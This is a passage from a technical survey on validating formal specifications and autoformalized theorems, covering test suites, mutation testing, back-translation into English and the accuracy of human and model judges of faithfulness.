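| Model | Specifications that passed all positive tests | Specifications that passed all tests | Share of the first group that failed a negative test |
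|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% | 13% |

Anyone who ran only the positive tests would thus have accepted a set of GPT-5.3-Codex specifications of which at least a quarter were unfaithful. In one of these problems, the program has to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct answer meets that condition, so no positive test can expose the mistake. But for the range from 3 to 6, one hacked program had answered (4, 5) and (3, 6), and the specification accepted this although 3 divides both 3 and 6. In another problem, the task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The specification required a rectangle but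 left out the condition on the ratio.

Models also wrote specifications that were too strong. In one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the correct outputs with a complicated union of intervals that excluded some of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave a simpler, correct description.

Testing a specification only on valid inputs also cannot show that a precondition is missing. Richter and Wehrheim had three models write postconditions for 164 Python problems, each with several hundred valid test inputs. Depending on the model, 59% to 87% of the postconditions held on all those inputs. But when a verifier searched beyond them for an input that violated the postcondition, only 12% to 13% survived, mainly because the models hadn't stated which inputs are valid. For the function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where n must be greater than 1 and not itself prime, the verifier reported a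 "bug" at n = 1. When the prompt also asked for the precondition, 67% to 81% survived.

### How many tests are enough

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many of the faulty specifications a smaller set of tests would have caught. If there are T tests of some kind, the specification passes P of them, and a tester runs k at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k)

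where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a specification fails 5 of 55 tests, for example, ten random tests catch it with a probability of 65% and twenty-five with a probability of 96%. In their data the chance rose quickly over the first few dozen tests and then levelled off. It rose slowest for positive tests of the postcondition, where some models' errors kept appearing until about 50 to 75 tests.

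They conclude that their tests are enough to catch most of the failures that tests of this kind expose. The calculation doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because it includes only specifications that failed at least one test in the full set. The curve leaves out any error that no contestant triggered, so the pass rates in the table are upper limits on the share of faithful specifications.

They also compared the tests with a model judge. GPT-5.3-Codex read the problem, some sample tests and its own specification, and decided whether the specification was correct. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 191 failed a test, and the judge accepted 49 of those (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. Some of these 26 may contain errors that the tests missed.

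### Test assertions in Dafny

Faria and colleagues used assertions like the one in `TestMax` to check specifications that models had written for existing programs. They removed all preconditions, postconditions and proof hints from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, comments and test assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, then had to restore what was missing. For 108 of the 110 programs, they produced a version that verified in at most eight attempts.

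The assertions caught a few weak postconditions. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In 7 of them, the program met its specification and only the assertions failed. Such errors may have been rare partly because the models could read the assertions they had to satisfy, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* hides most of its tests.

The researchers found that 106 of the 110 generated specifications were logically equivalent to an expert's. Three of the others had a precondition that was too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Ordinary assertions are bad at finding either fault. After a call, Dafny assumes that the postcondition holds, so a stronger postcondition only makes the assertion easier to prove. Verifying the program against its specification doesn't help if the specification describes incidental behavior of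 the program.

This happened with a function that returns "an index" at which a value occurs in an array. The program searches from the left, so it always finds the first occurrence, and one generated postcondition required the first occurrence. In the array [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and the source allows either answer. The test file contains an assertion that the answer is 0, marked as one that Dafny should fail to prove. With the faulty postcondition, Dafny proves it, which exposes the mistake. Faria and colleagues call this a negative test because they expect the proof to fail. In the terms used here it is a positive test, because it checks that the specification still allows position 3 as an answer.

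They used marked statements of this kind on the four faulty programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications. They already knew where the errors were, so the experiment did not measure how often a tester would think of the right statement without that knowledge.

### Mutation testing

A tester can also try wrong programs instead of wrong outputs. *Mutation testing* makes a small change to a program that meets its specification, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or adding 1 to a result, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program, the *mutant*, no longer verifies, the specification has "killed" it. If it still verifies, the specification may lack a clause. The specification in the first version of `Max` kills a mutant that returns the smallest element but not one that adds 5 to the result.

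*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) describes a tool with 40 ways of changing a Dafny program and applies it to 794 real programs. The researchers manually examined some of the changed programs that still passed verification and found five weak specifications, about one in every 241 lines of code. *IronSpec* (2024) includes a variant of this method that changes the specification instead of the program. This variant, automatic sanity checks and hand-written test proofs together uncovered ten errors in the specifications of six real verified systems. The developers of those systems had proved their code correct, so even careful specifications can benefit from such tests.

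The share of mutants that a specification kills can serve as a rough measure of its completeness. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, compared this score with human judgment on 20 specifications of Java programs. The 8 that people considered complete killed 91% of the mutants on average, and the 12 that people considered incomplete killed 77%. Scores varied a good deal within each group, with a standard deviation of 19 points among the incomplete ones, so the score is weak evidence of whether any one specification is complete.

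A surviving mutant has several possible explanations:

- The change made no difference to what the program returns.
- The verifier failed to find the input on which the mutant goes wrong. For GPT-5's specifications, Richter and Wehrheim found one that caught every mutant on 83 of the 164 problems when they supplied such inputs, and on 68 when the verifier had to find them.
- The source allows both behaviours. A search from the right is a legitimate mutant of the search from the left.
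- The specification is too weak.

*DafnyCert* (2026) rules out the first explanation by certifying a specification as weak only if it finds another program that verifies and a valid input on which the two programs return different outputs. A correct specification that asks for "an index" also counts as weak, because it can allow several outputs, so a person still has to check whether the source permits both programs' outputs. If the other program fails an existing test, the specification probably omits a requirement that someone once cared about.

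Mutation testing also favours specifications that are too strong. The postcondition that demands the first occurrence scores higher because it kills the mutant that searches from the right, although that mutant is correct. Mutation testing therefore has to be combined with positive tests, preferably ones that do not come from the program itself.

### Tests written by a model

Few specifications have many contestants to test them, and writing tests by hand is tedious, so one option is to have a language model write them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) studies this approach for Alloy, a language for describing how objects in a system relate to each other. An Alloy test is a complete description of a small situation, such as one student, one course and the fact that the student is enrolled in it.

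The tests have to be varied to be useful. One requirement in the study is "Only students can be enrolled in courses", in a model where a person can be a student, a professor, both or neither. A common mistake is to write that no professor is enrolled. This version correctly accepts a world with one enrolled student who is not a professor, and correctly rejects a world with an enrolled professor who is not a student. But it wrongly rejects a world where the enrolled person is both.

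GPT-5 received the English text of 43 requirements and wrote three positive and three negative tests for each. Of these 258 tests, 247 (96%) were valid according to a reference specification. Cunha and Macedo ran tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. With one of each kind, the tests missed an average of 38% of the wrong specifications for a requirement. With three of each they missed 10%, and with five of each 6%. Even then, GPT-5's tests caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements counted.

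These figures are somewhat optimistic because they cover only the requirements for which all of GPT-5's tests were valid, and those requirements can't be identified without a reference.

A model that misreads the source can write the same misreading into both the specification and the tests, and everything will pass. The Alloy study shows how this could happen. In three runs, GPT-5 wrote 14 tests that ran properly but disagreed with the reference, 13 of them negative. Nine concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 interpreted colleagues as all other professors, whereas in the reference they are professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake, and this requirement had more distinct wrong specifications than any other in its model. GPT-5 repeated the mistake in every run, so asking it again would not have helped. A second model that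 formalizes the text separately may well misread the same word.

The objection is weaker for other kinds of error. The 14 tests came from only four of the 43 requirements, and Cunha and Macedo consider the requirements behind the negative tests ambiguous to people as well. Many faulty specifications are slips rather than misunderstandings. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems whose specification it had got wrong, so it had probably understood most of them. It also failed on different problems in different runs, solving 76% of the problems at least once in three runs but only 35% every time. A model that forgets a clause while writing the specification can still write a test that requires it. None of these studies had one model write both the specification and the tests and then counted shared errors, so the size of the problem is unknown.

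It helps if the model writes the tests from the source alone, before it has seen any specification. A person should then read at least the tests for ambiguous passages, since tests are easier to read than the formal text. Under GPT-5's reading of "colleagues", for example, a professor may not enrol in a course that another professor teaches, even if the two have never taught together. Someone who works at the university can immediately say whether that is the rule.

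## Translating the formal statement back into ordinary language

The people who know best what a statement should mean often cannot read Lean or Dafny, but they can compare an English version with the source. A *back-translation* is an ordinary-language version of the formal statement, written by a person or, more often, a language model that has not seen the source. If the back-translation and the source differ in meaning, either the formal statement is unfaithful or the translator made a mistake.

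### Carrying out the check

1. Give the translator the formal statement without the source, without comments, and with neutral names.
2. Add the definitions the statement relies on and any library conventions that affect its meaning.
3. Ask for a literal rendering that keeps every hypothesis and the order of the quantifiers.
4. Ask whether the back-translation implies the source, and whether the source implies the back-translation.

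Step 1 matters because a translator who knows what the author intended tends to write that instead of what the statement says. Names can reveal the intention. A translator who sees that the Dafny method with the incomplete postcondition is called `Max` will probably write "returns the maximum", although the postcondition also accepts 9 for the list [1, 4, 2]. Comments can mislead a translator even more. In *Herald*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate mathematics into Lean, and one of its outputs consisted entirely of comments. Lean found no errors because there was no theorem to check, and the output passed the back-translation check because its comments closely resembled the original problem.

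Without the definitions (step 2), a translator has to guess. In Lean's mathematical library, Gamma is a family of groups of matrices, and the theorem `Gamma 0 = ⊥` means that the group for 0 is trivial. In an older dataset, the model had only the short name and described Gamma as a function that turns a number k into a certain 2 × 2 matrix. Gao and colleagues got this right by supplying the full name, `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma`, and related statements. They also translated the library in order of dependence, so that the model had a description of each definition before translating any theorem that used it.

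The translator should also see what Lean adds automatically. The source of one exercise states that the polynomial x² + y² − 1 is irreducible, meaning that it has no nontrivial factors. The formal version used X and Y without declaring them, and Lean took them to be arbitrary polynomials in one variable. That makes the claim false, since X and Y could both be 0. The statement still passed the check. Lean's `#check` command prints a theorem with such variables included, so its output is better to translate than the code as written.

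For step 3, the prompt has to forbid improvements. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) contains suitable wording, though it was written for paraphrasing proofs. The prompt tells the model not to change any quantifier or hypothesis, and adds, "If the original is awkward, incomplete, or even wrong, preserve it faithfully".

The two questions in step 4 come from *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to audit formalized textbooks. The table applies them to the three versions of the extreme value theorem, assuming that the back-translations are literal and that the source tacitly excludes the empty set.

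| Back-translation implies source | Source implies back-translation | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | Version A |
| Yes | No | Stronger than the source | Version B, without "nonempty" |
| No | Yes | Weaker than the source | Version C, quantifiers swapped |
| No | No | A different claim | A theorem with its implication reversed |

As with shadow theorems, "implies" can't have its strict logical meaning here, because a true source statement follows logically from anything, including version C. It has to mean that one text follows directly from the other, without a new proof of the theorem. Meek and colleagues also require the two texts to be similar in meaning.

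They accept statements in the second row as sound generalizations. This is reasonable if the statement has a complete Lean proof, but version B, in the same row, is false. For a statement without a proof, "stronger" often means that the translator dropped a hypothesis, so the next step should be to look for a counterexample.

Whoever compares the texts also needs the passage around the source, because textbooks often state a hypothesis once and then rely on it for pages. It helps to allow the answer "cannot tell". Under the judging instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), the model gives such a verdict only when the source or the code leaves something unspecified. The model must also match each phrase of the source with a part of the formal text, which makes a phrase without a counterpart easy to see. People and models both make mistakes in this comparison,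 so for written rules some researchers instead formalize the back-translation and use a solver to compare the two formal versions.

### Two translations of version C

A literal back-translation of version C is:

> Let K be a nonempty compact set of real numbers, and let f be a function from the real numbers to the real numbers that is continuous on K. Then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

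Someone who compares this with "attains its maximum" can see that x comes after y and may depend on it. The source implies the back-translation but doesn't follow from it, so the check correctly rejects version C.

A fluent translator might write instead:

> A continuous function on a nonempty compact set of real numbers attains its maximum.

This is the theorem any mathematician expects after those hypotheses, and it appears many times in a language model's training data. The answer to both questions is now "yes", so the misformalization passes. The person comparing the texts cannot notice the mistake, because it no longer appears in anything they read.

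English word order can blur the difference too. "There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K" normally expresses version A, but a careless writer could produce the same sentence from version C. The safest rendering puts all the quantifiers first, in their formal order. In some theorems, the hypothesis and conclusion differ almost only in that order. One exercise that Gao and colleagues' model formalized correctly concerns a linear map T. It assumes that for every vector v there is a number k such that Tv = kv, and concludes that there is a number k such that for every vector v, Tv = kv. A back-translation that mixes up the order makes this theorem look like a tautology.

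### Whether this direction is easier

The check makes sense only if models translate out of a formal language more reliably than into it. There are good reasons to expect this. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, points out that a formal language is a closed system with explicit rules, whereas ordinary mathematical language has no clear limits. A formalizer has to find the unstated hypotheses, choose among library definitions and satisfy the compiler, while a back-translator is given all the hypotheses and can choose among many correct wordings.

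In the best-known measurement, from 2022, Wu and colleagues had Codex translate 38 Isabelle theorems, lemmas and definitions into English. They found 36 of the translations coherent and 29 (76%) more or less correct, whereas only 25% of Codex's translations into Isabelle were perfect.

The gap between 76% and 25% overstates the difference between the two directions. An Isabelle expert chose the 38 items from advanced mathematics, and many were famous theorems, whereas the problems for the other direction were a random sample of competition questions. The standards also differed. Wu and colleagues assumed that a human reader would supply obvious context and correct mistakes where the intended meaning was clear. This standard is fair for documentation but poor for checking, because a reader who corrects mistakes will also correct the ones the check is supposed to find.

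Some of the 38 translations are wrong when read strictly. One Isabelle theorem states that the sum of 1/(n + 1)² is π²/6. Isabelle starts the sum at n = 0, but Codex's translation starts it at n = 1, which drops the first term and makes the equation false. A checker who trusted this back-translation would have rejected a correct theorem. Current models are much better than Codex, and later studies have mostly measured the whole check rather than the translator alone.

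### Accepted statements that were wrong

Gao and colleagues ran the check with three models. Their own model wrote the Lean statement, a second translated it back into ordinary language, and a third compared the result with the source. Their model made 128 attempts at each of 185 undergraduate exercises from the ProofNet benchmark, and an exercise counted as successfully formalized if any attempt compiled and passed the comparison.

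The check accepted a statement for 151 exercises. Human experts read the first accepted statement for each and found 101 correct, 24 with a minor error and 26 with a major one, a precision of 67%. For a competing model, 42 of 72 accepted statements were correct (58%). The headline result in *Herald*, 96.7% on the competition benchmark miniF2F, is a pass rate on the same check, and experts did not review those accepted statements in this way.

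The 128 attempts make false acceptances more likely. If a model never formalizes some exercise correctly, and the check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each attempt, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%. Generating many candidates and keeping the first that passes therefore requires a much stricter check than testing a single candidate.

The check also rejected correct statements. One exercise is to show that if a product of nonempty topological spaces is regular (a condition on how well open sets separate points from closed sets), then each of the spaces is regular. The Lean version was correct, but the back-translator reversed the implication and wrote that if each space is regular, the product is regular. This is also a true and familiar theorem, but a different one, and the third model rejected the pair. Gao and colleagues give only this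 example, because searching the rejected attempts for others was impractical.

In *FMC*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a single model, DeepSeek-R1, to formalize Olympiad problems, translate the formal statements back and compare the translations with the original problems. If a statement failed, the model received the reasons and tried again. Of 4,798 problems, 3,922 ended with an accepted statement. Xie and colleagues call this 81.74% "formalization accuracy", but it is only the share that their own check accepted.

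They also measured the check's accuracy, with less favourable results. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 Lean statements compiled. The published percentages are consistent with 32 of the 58 being faithful and the check accepting 30 of those, along with 13 of the 26 unfaithful ones. That is a recall of 94% and a precision of 70%. When they kept DeepSeek-R1 as translator and changed only the judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted 7 of the 26 unfaithful statements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 23.

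If the 70% precision held for the whole collection, nearly 1,200 of the 3,922 problems would have unfaithful statements. The true number could be lower, because the sample included geometry problems, which the collection excludes because early results on them were poor. It could also be higher, because the model had several attempts at each problem and could revise a rejected statement to meet the judge's objections.

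In one accepted problem, a magician distributes a hundred cards over three boxes, and the task is to count the distributions that make a certain trick work. The Lean statement defines the boxes as `{∅, ∅, ∅}`, with a comment that this is a placeholder. Lean sets ignore repetition, so this set has one member, an empty box. The theorem's conclusion is that three of the boxes are nonempty, and the theorem never uses the number of distributions. The comment may have helped the back-translator guess the problem. The instructions did little to prevent guessing, since they asked only for a conversion into natural language without analysis.

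### The numerical analysis audit

Meek and colleagues used different models for the two steps, hoping the models would not share blind spots. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. DeepSeek V4 Pro then translated each Lean statement back without seeing the textbook, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, answered the two implication questions. For comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro also judged each Lean statement directly against the source.

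The audit scores a statement as "faithful" if its back-translation and the source imply each other, "stronger" if only the back-translation implies the source, and "different" if the back-translation does not imply the source. Weaker statements count as different. Meek and colleagues applied these scores to their own project and to two earlier ones: M2F, which formalized analysis texts, and RepoProver, which formalized a textbook on algebraic combinatorics.

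| Project | Method | Faithful | Stronger | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meek and colleagues' own | Direct | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| | Back-translation | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| M2F | Direct | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| | Back-translation | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| RepoProver | Direct | 82% | 1% | 18% |
| | Back-translation | 69% | 11% | 19% |

Both methods found many unfaithful statements in projects where Lean had accepted nearly all the proofs. In one case, the textbook theorem covers matrices of every size n, but the Lean project states it only for n = 1 to n = 7, as seven separate theorems. A back-translation makes that restriction obvious even to someone who has never used Lean. For all but 30 of M2F's 1,864 items, the "source" was a description that M2F had generated itself, so the M2F figures mainly measure whether its code matches its own comments.

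The rates of "different" verdicts are nearly the same for both methods, which Meek and colleagues see as evidence that the judges did not invent the problem. The methods agreed much less about which statements were faulty. If "stronger" counts as acceptable, they gave the same verdict on 73% of the items in Meek and colleagues' own project, 75% in M2F and 78% in RepoProver. But most RepoProver statements passed under either method, so two methods that flagged statements at random, at the rates in the table, would agree on about 70%. The published figures imply that well under half of the RepoProver statements flagged by one method were also flagged by the other. The overall rates are therefore more believable than the verdict on any single statement.

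It isn't known which method was right when their verdicts differed. Two team members with Lean expertise regraded 20 of the direct verdicts and agreed with 18, but they did not regrade verdicts based on back-translations.

Back-translation also produced many more "stronger" verdicts, 152 against 12 for RepoProver. The instructions probably explain part of this, since only the back-translation judge was told to score a more abstract setting as "stronger". Lost hypotheses may explain another part. If the back-translator omits a hypothesis from a faithful Lean statement, the English text claims more than the source, and the statement passes as "stronger". If it omits a hypothesis that the Lean statement should not have contained, the statement passes as "faithful".

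The audit's translator was also not completely blind, because it received each item's name along with the code. It did not receive the project's definitions. The audit checked the textbook's own definitions as separate items, which should catch mistakes in those, but if a theorem relied on a wrong helper definition, its translation could still match the intended statement.

### Translation by fixed rules

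A program can also translate formal statements by fixed rules, without a language model. Ranta describes one such system, Informath, which handles statements from the proof assistants Lean, Agda and Rocq. It first converts the statement into Dedukti, a minimal formal language designed for exchange between proof assistants. It then converts the Dedukti version into a tree that records grammatical information, such as which words are adjectives, and a grammar for each natural language turns the tree into sentences. One of Ranta's examples is a Lean statement that ab + bc is even for all odd integers a and c and every integer b. Informath's English version introduces a and c, adds in a second sentence that both are odd, and ends with "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." Informath produces French, German and Swedish versions from the same tree.

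A rule-based translator has no information about which theorem the author had in mind. It builds the translation of the whole from the translations of the parts, so if the formalizer had forgotten to require that c is odd, the English text would omit the condition too. A language model might add it because the claim is false without it (for a = b = 1 and c = 2, the sum is 3). This is a strong argument for using rules to check faithfulness.

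The main objection to rule-based tools is readability. Ranta quotes critics who call their output rigid and the tools hard to build. He concedes that earlier systems became hard to read as statements grew more complex, and treats fluency as an open research problem. Making the output more fluent also brings back some of the risk of changing the meaning. In the example above, Informath moved "for all integers b" to the end of the sentence, which is harmless there. In version C, the same move would put "for every y in K" after "there is an x in K", and the sentence would read like version A. A rule-based translator used for checking should never move one quantifier past another.

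### Errors that survive

**The translator repairs the statement.** The fluent translation of version C is the extreme case, but repairs can be smaller. Wu and colleagues used a formal version of the mean value theorem in which the function is differentiable on the whole interval from a to b, including the endpoints. Codex's translation required differentiability only between the endpoints, as textbooks usually do, but left out the textbook condition that the function is also continuous at them. The translated theorem is false for a function that jumps at an endpoint. Codex apparently drew on the familiar theorem as well as the code.

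Ordinary phrases can also hide a mistake when the translator isn't trying to repair the statement. In one exercise in *Herald*, 1729 is described as the smallest positive integer that is the sum of two different cubes in two ways. The Lean version, which passed the check, counts reordering the cubes as a second way, so 1 also qualifies (1³ + 0³ and 0³ + 1³). The phrase "in two ways" fits both the correct and the faulty version.

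A back-translation can omit a condition that is in the formal statement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set to itself leaves some point fixed. The Isabelle version includes the condition that the set is nonempty, but Codex's translation left it out. Codex would probably have written the same sentence if the Isabelle version had lacked the condition, so a reader can't tell from the translation whether it is there. Codex also turned a theorem about products of any number of compact spaces into one about finitely many, and kept only one direction of an "if and only if".

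One remedy is to request a numbered list with one sentence for each bracket in the Lean statement. A person or a simple script can then count the items to check for a dropped hypothesis, though the sentences themselves may still be wrong. None of these studies tested this.

A back-translation can read correctly even when a formal definition differs from the usual meaning of the word. For example, a literal rendering of the statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n looks correct, but Lean's subtraction makes the statement false at n = 0. Rule-based translation does not help, because its dictionary maps each symbol to the usual word or sign regardless of how the symbol is defined. The faulty definition in *Formal Conjectures* would cause the same problem. A theorem about "polynomials with only odd coefficients" reads well until someone also translates the definition and sees that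 no polynomial satisfies it.

Unfolding every definition is impractical in research mathematics, where the Liquid Tensor Experiment's two-line theorem rests on several thousand definitions. A workable compromise is to unfold every definition the project introduced, keep the library's names for standard concepts, and attach a short list of conventions for operations such as subtraction and division. The translator can then write "n − 1, or 0 if n is 0", so that a reader comparing the translation with the source can notice a mismatch.

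## How reliably people and models judge that two statements agree

A back-translation is useful only if someone then judges correctly whether it agrees with the source. A reviewer who can read Lean may make the same judgment by comparing the formal statement with the source directly. Researchers have measured error rates for this judgment mostly in reviewers and models that read the formal code.

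### Expert review

In one miniF2F problem, the numbers r + 19/100, r + 20/100, ..., r + 91/100 are each rounded down to a whole number, and the results add up to 546. The task is to show that 100r, rounded down, is 743. The Lean version adds up `Int.floor (r + k / 100)` for natural numbers k from 19 to 91. A reviewer has to compare the endpoints, rounding, total and conclusion with the source, and also check how Lean evaluates `k / 100`. Lean drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers, which would turn 19/100 into 0. That doesn't happen here, because r is a real number and Lean converts k to a real number before dividing. A mathematician who doesn't know that rule cannot judge whether the Lean version matches the source.

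In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts review ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet with their existing Lean statements. The six reviewers were senior doctoral students who work with Lean, and they trained together on the criteria and borderline cases. Two of them independently judged whether each statement matched its problem and gave written reasons for every rejection, and a third, more senior reviewer settled disagreements. In an exercise about the degree of an algebraic number, for example, the reviewers found that the Lean statement had 11 in place of √11 and "less than 80" in place of "at most 80".

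They rejected 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. People had written these statements, and other researchers had used them for years.

Chen and colleagues report neither how long the review took nor how often the first two reviewers disagreed. If each reading takes ten minutes, reading 859 statements twice takes about 290 hours. At the same pace, two readings of each of the 509,358 statements in the training collection that accompanies *CriticLean* would take about 170,000 hours. Experts can therefore review a benchmark or the main theorems of a project, but not a large training set.

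Careful experts also accept unfaithful statements. For *FYAN*, a system for formalizing whole documents, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 statements from the ConsistencyCheck benchmark, 150 of them labelled faithful, and found that 8 of those 150 were not equivalent to the source. One of the eight formalizes an exercise about two permutations σ and τ whose product is the identity. The exercise assumes that no element is moved by both, but the Lean version assumes that every element is moved by exactly one of them. If στ is the identity, σ and τ move the same elements, so no such permutations exist and the theorem is trivially true. Looking for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses would have revealed the error. If 8 in 150 is typical, the benchmark's reviewers missed roughly a tenth of its unfaithful statements, though eight cases allow only a rough estimate.

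Experts can disagree about whether a formal statement is faithful without either side being wrong. A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds the hypothesis that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout but the exercise does not state. The ConsistencyCheck reviewers accepted this version, but Zhao and colleagues count it as unfaithful. A team of reviewers has to settle in advance whether to judge an exercise on its own or in the context of its book.

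### A single model judge

The simplest model judge receives the source and the formal statement in one prompt and outputs whether they agree. Chen and colleagues tested seven such judges on ConsistencyCheck. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unfaithful statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% | about 37% |
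| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | about 25% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 82.9% | about 18% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 87.3% | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 84.7% | 79.0% | about 23% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.9% | 75.5% | 95.4% | about 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.3% | about 49% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best accuracy because it accepts nearly every faithful statement, and most statements in the set are faithful. But it accepts twice as many unfaithful statements as GPT-5, so GPT-5 is the better choice for keeping bad statements out of a library, although it ranks third in accuracy. The scores imply that about 38% of the labels are "unfaithful", more than the 26% implied by the two published error rates. The reviewers also marked miniF2F statements as wrong when they contained a final answer missing from the problem text, which may explain the difference.

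These models are from 2025. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small and cheap model, the same kind of task on their 300 statements. It agreed with the original labels 88.3% of the time. GPT-5's rates in the table would give about 82% on a sample with equally many faithful and unfaithful statements.

A judge can estimate the overall share of correct statements well even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel. Human reviewers for Chen and colleagues judged 86.1% of one formalizer's miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct. Qwen3-235B had accepted 87.7% and 65.6%. Part of this agreement is automatic, since both counts treat statements that don't compile as wrong, and about a fifth of the ProofNet outputs didn't compile. The errors don't always cancel. The judge that Ospanov and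 colleagues tested accepted far more translations than the experts did.

Training can make a judge stricter. *CriticLean* trained several models on examples labelled by people and tested them on 500 pairs, half of them unfaithful. Before training, Qwen3-32B accepted 96.0% of the faithful statements and 24.8% of the unfaithful ones. Afterwards it accepted 88.4% and 14.4%. Accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 87.0%, because an increase in false rejections offset most of the drop in false acceptances.

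A judge's precision also depends on where the problems come from. When people inspected statements that had passed the *CriticLean* pipeline, they found 69% correct for one source of contest problems, 84% for another and 100% for a third.

### Requiring two judges to agree

One way to reduce false acceptances is to accept a statement only if two models both approve it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, tested this with QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B on 800 problems from existing benchmarks. The faithful examples were the benchmarks' own Lean statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the unfaithful ones by altering those statements so that each still compiled and was more than 95% identical to the original, character by character.

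The vote accepted 5.79% of the altered statements and 59.67% of the originals. The table applies these rates, and those of each model alone, to 1,000 statements, 200 of them unfaithful.

| | QwQ-32B alone | Qwen3-32B alone | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 557 | 608 | 489 |
| Unfaithful among the accepted | 17 | 19 | 12 |
| Faithful but rejected | 259 | 211 | 323 |
| Unfaithful share of the accepted | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

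Of the 511 statements that the vote rejects, 323 are faithful. Compared with Qwen3-32B alone, the vote rejects 7 more unfaithful statements and 112 more faithful ones. That is acceptable for Guo and colleagues, whose formalizer can rewrite a rejected statement, but it is a poor trade-off for someone who needs a particular theorem and has to read every rejected statement to find out what is wrong with it.

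The vote gains so little because the two models make many of the same mistakes. QwQ-32B accepted 8.29% of the altered statements and Qwen3-32B accepted 9.50%. If their errors were unrelated, both models would accept the same altered statement about 0.8% of the time, or fewer than 2 of the 200 instead of 12. Qwen3-32B also accepted about 70% of the altered statements that QwQ-32B accepted. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team, and models from different developers might overlap less.

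The "faithful" examples come from benchmarks that include ProofNet and miniF2F, where the ConsistencyCheck reviewers found many errors, so some of the 323 rejections may be correct. The 5.79% rate applies only to errors that a model inserted on purpose. If the vote accepted 20% of the errors in real translations, 40 of the accepted statements, or about 8%, would be unfaithful.

### Invented and natural errors

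Tests often use invented errors because they are easy to produce and already labelled. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used them in *FormaRL* to test three judges, one of which they needed as a reward signal for training a formalizer. They measured recall on the translations that come with miniF2F and ProofNet, and had a language model write unfaithful versions by adding, removing or changing conditions and conclusions. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 1.4% of the unfaithful versions for miniF2F and 6.5% for ProofNet.

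The same experiment also gives evidence about natural errors. The ConsistencyCheck reviewers found 38.5% of the ProofNet translations unfaithful, but DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.8% of all the translations. Even if it accepted every faithful one (61.5%), the remaining 15.3% were unfaithful, so it accepted at least about 40% of the unfaithful translations. The last column gives this minimum for each judge.

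| Judge | ProofNet translations accepted | Invented errors accepted | Natural errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 20.3% | at least 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8% | 6.5% | at least 40% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 9.2% | at least 29% |

ProofNet exists in several editions, and the minimum would be lower if Huang and colleagues used one with fewer errors. But the gap between the two kinds of error is large, and the same models judged both under the same instructions. *CriticLean* also supports the finding that models accept real translation errors more often than invented ones. On miniF2F in the *FormaRL* test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 87% of the supposedly faithful statements and 8% of the invented errors. On the *CriticLean* pairs, where most of the unfaithful statements are real translation errors, it accepted 90% of the faithful statements and 68% of the unfaithful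 ones. Prompts and problems differed between the two tests. A similar comparison with the results of Guo and colleagues is inconclusive for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, because both models accepted more of the faithful and the unfaithful statements on the *CriticLean* pairs.

Invented errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A model that inserts an error on purpose has to recognise it as an error, and a judge with similar training will often recognise it too, whereas a natural error is one the translator did not notice. The altered statement also starts from a translation that is supposed to be correct, so it usually has one visible mismatch with the source, such as a missing condition or a different number.

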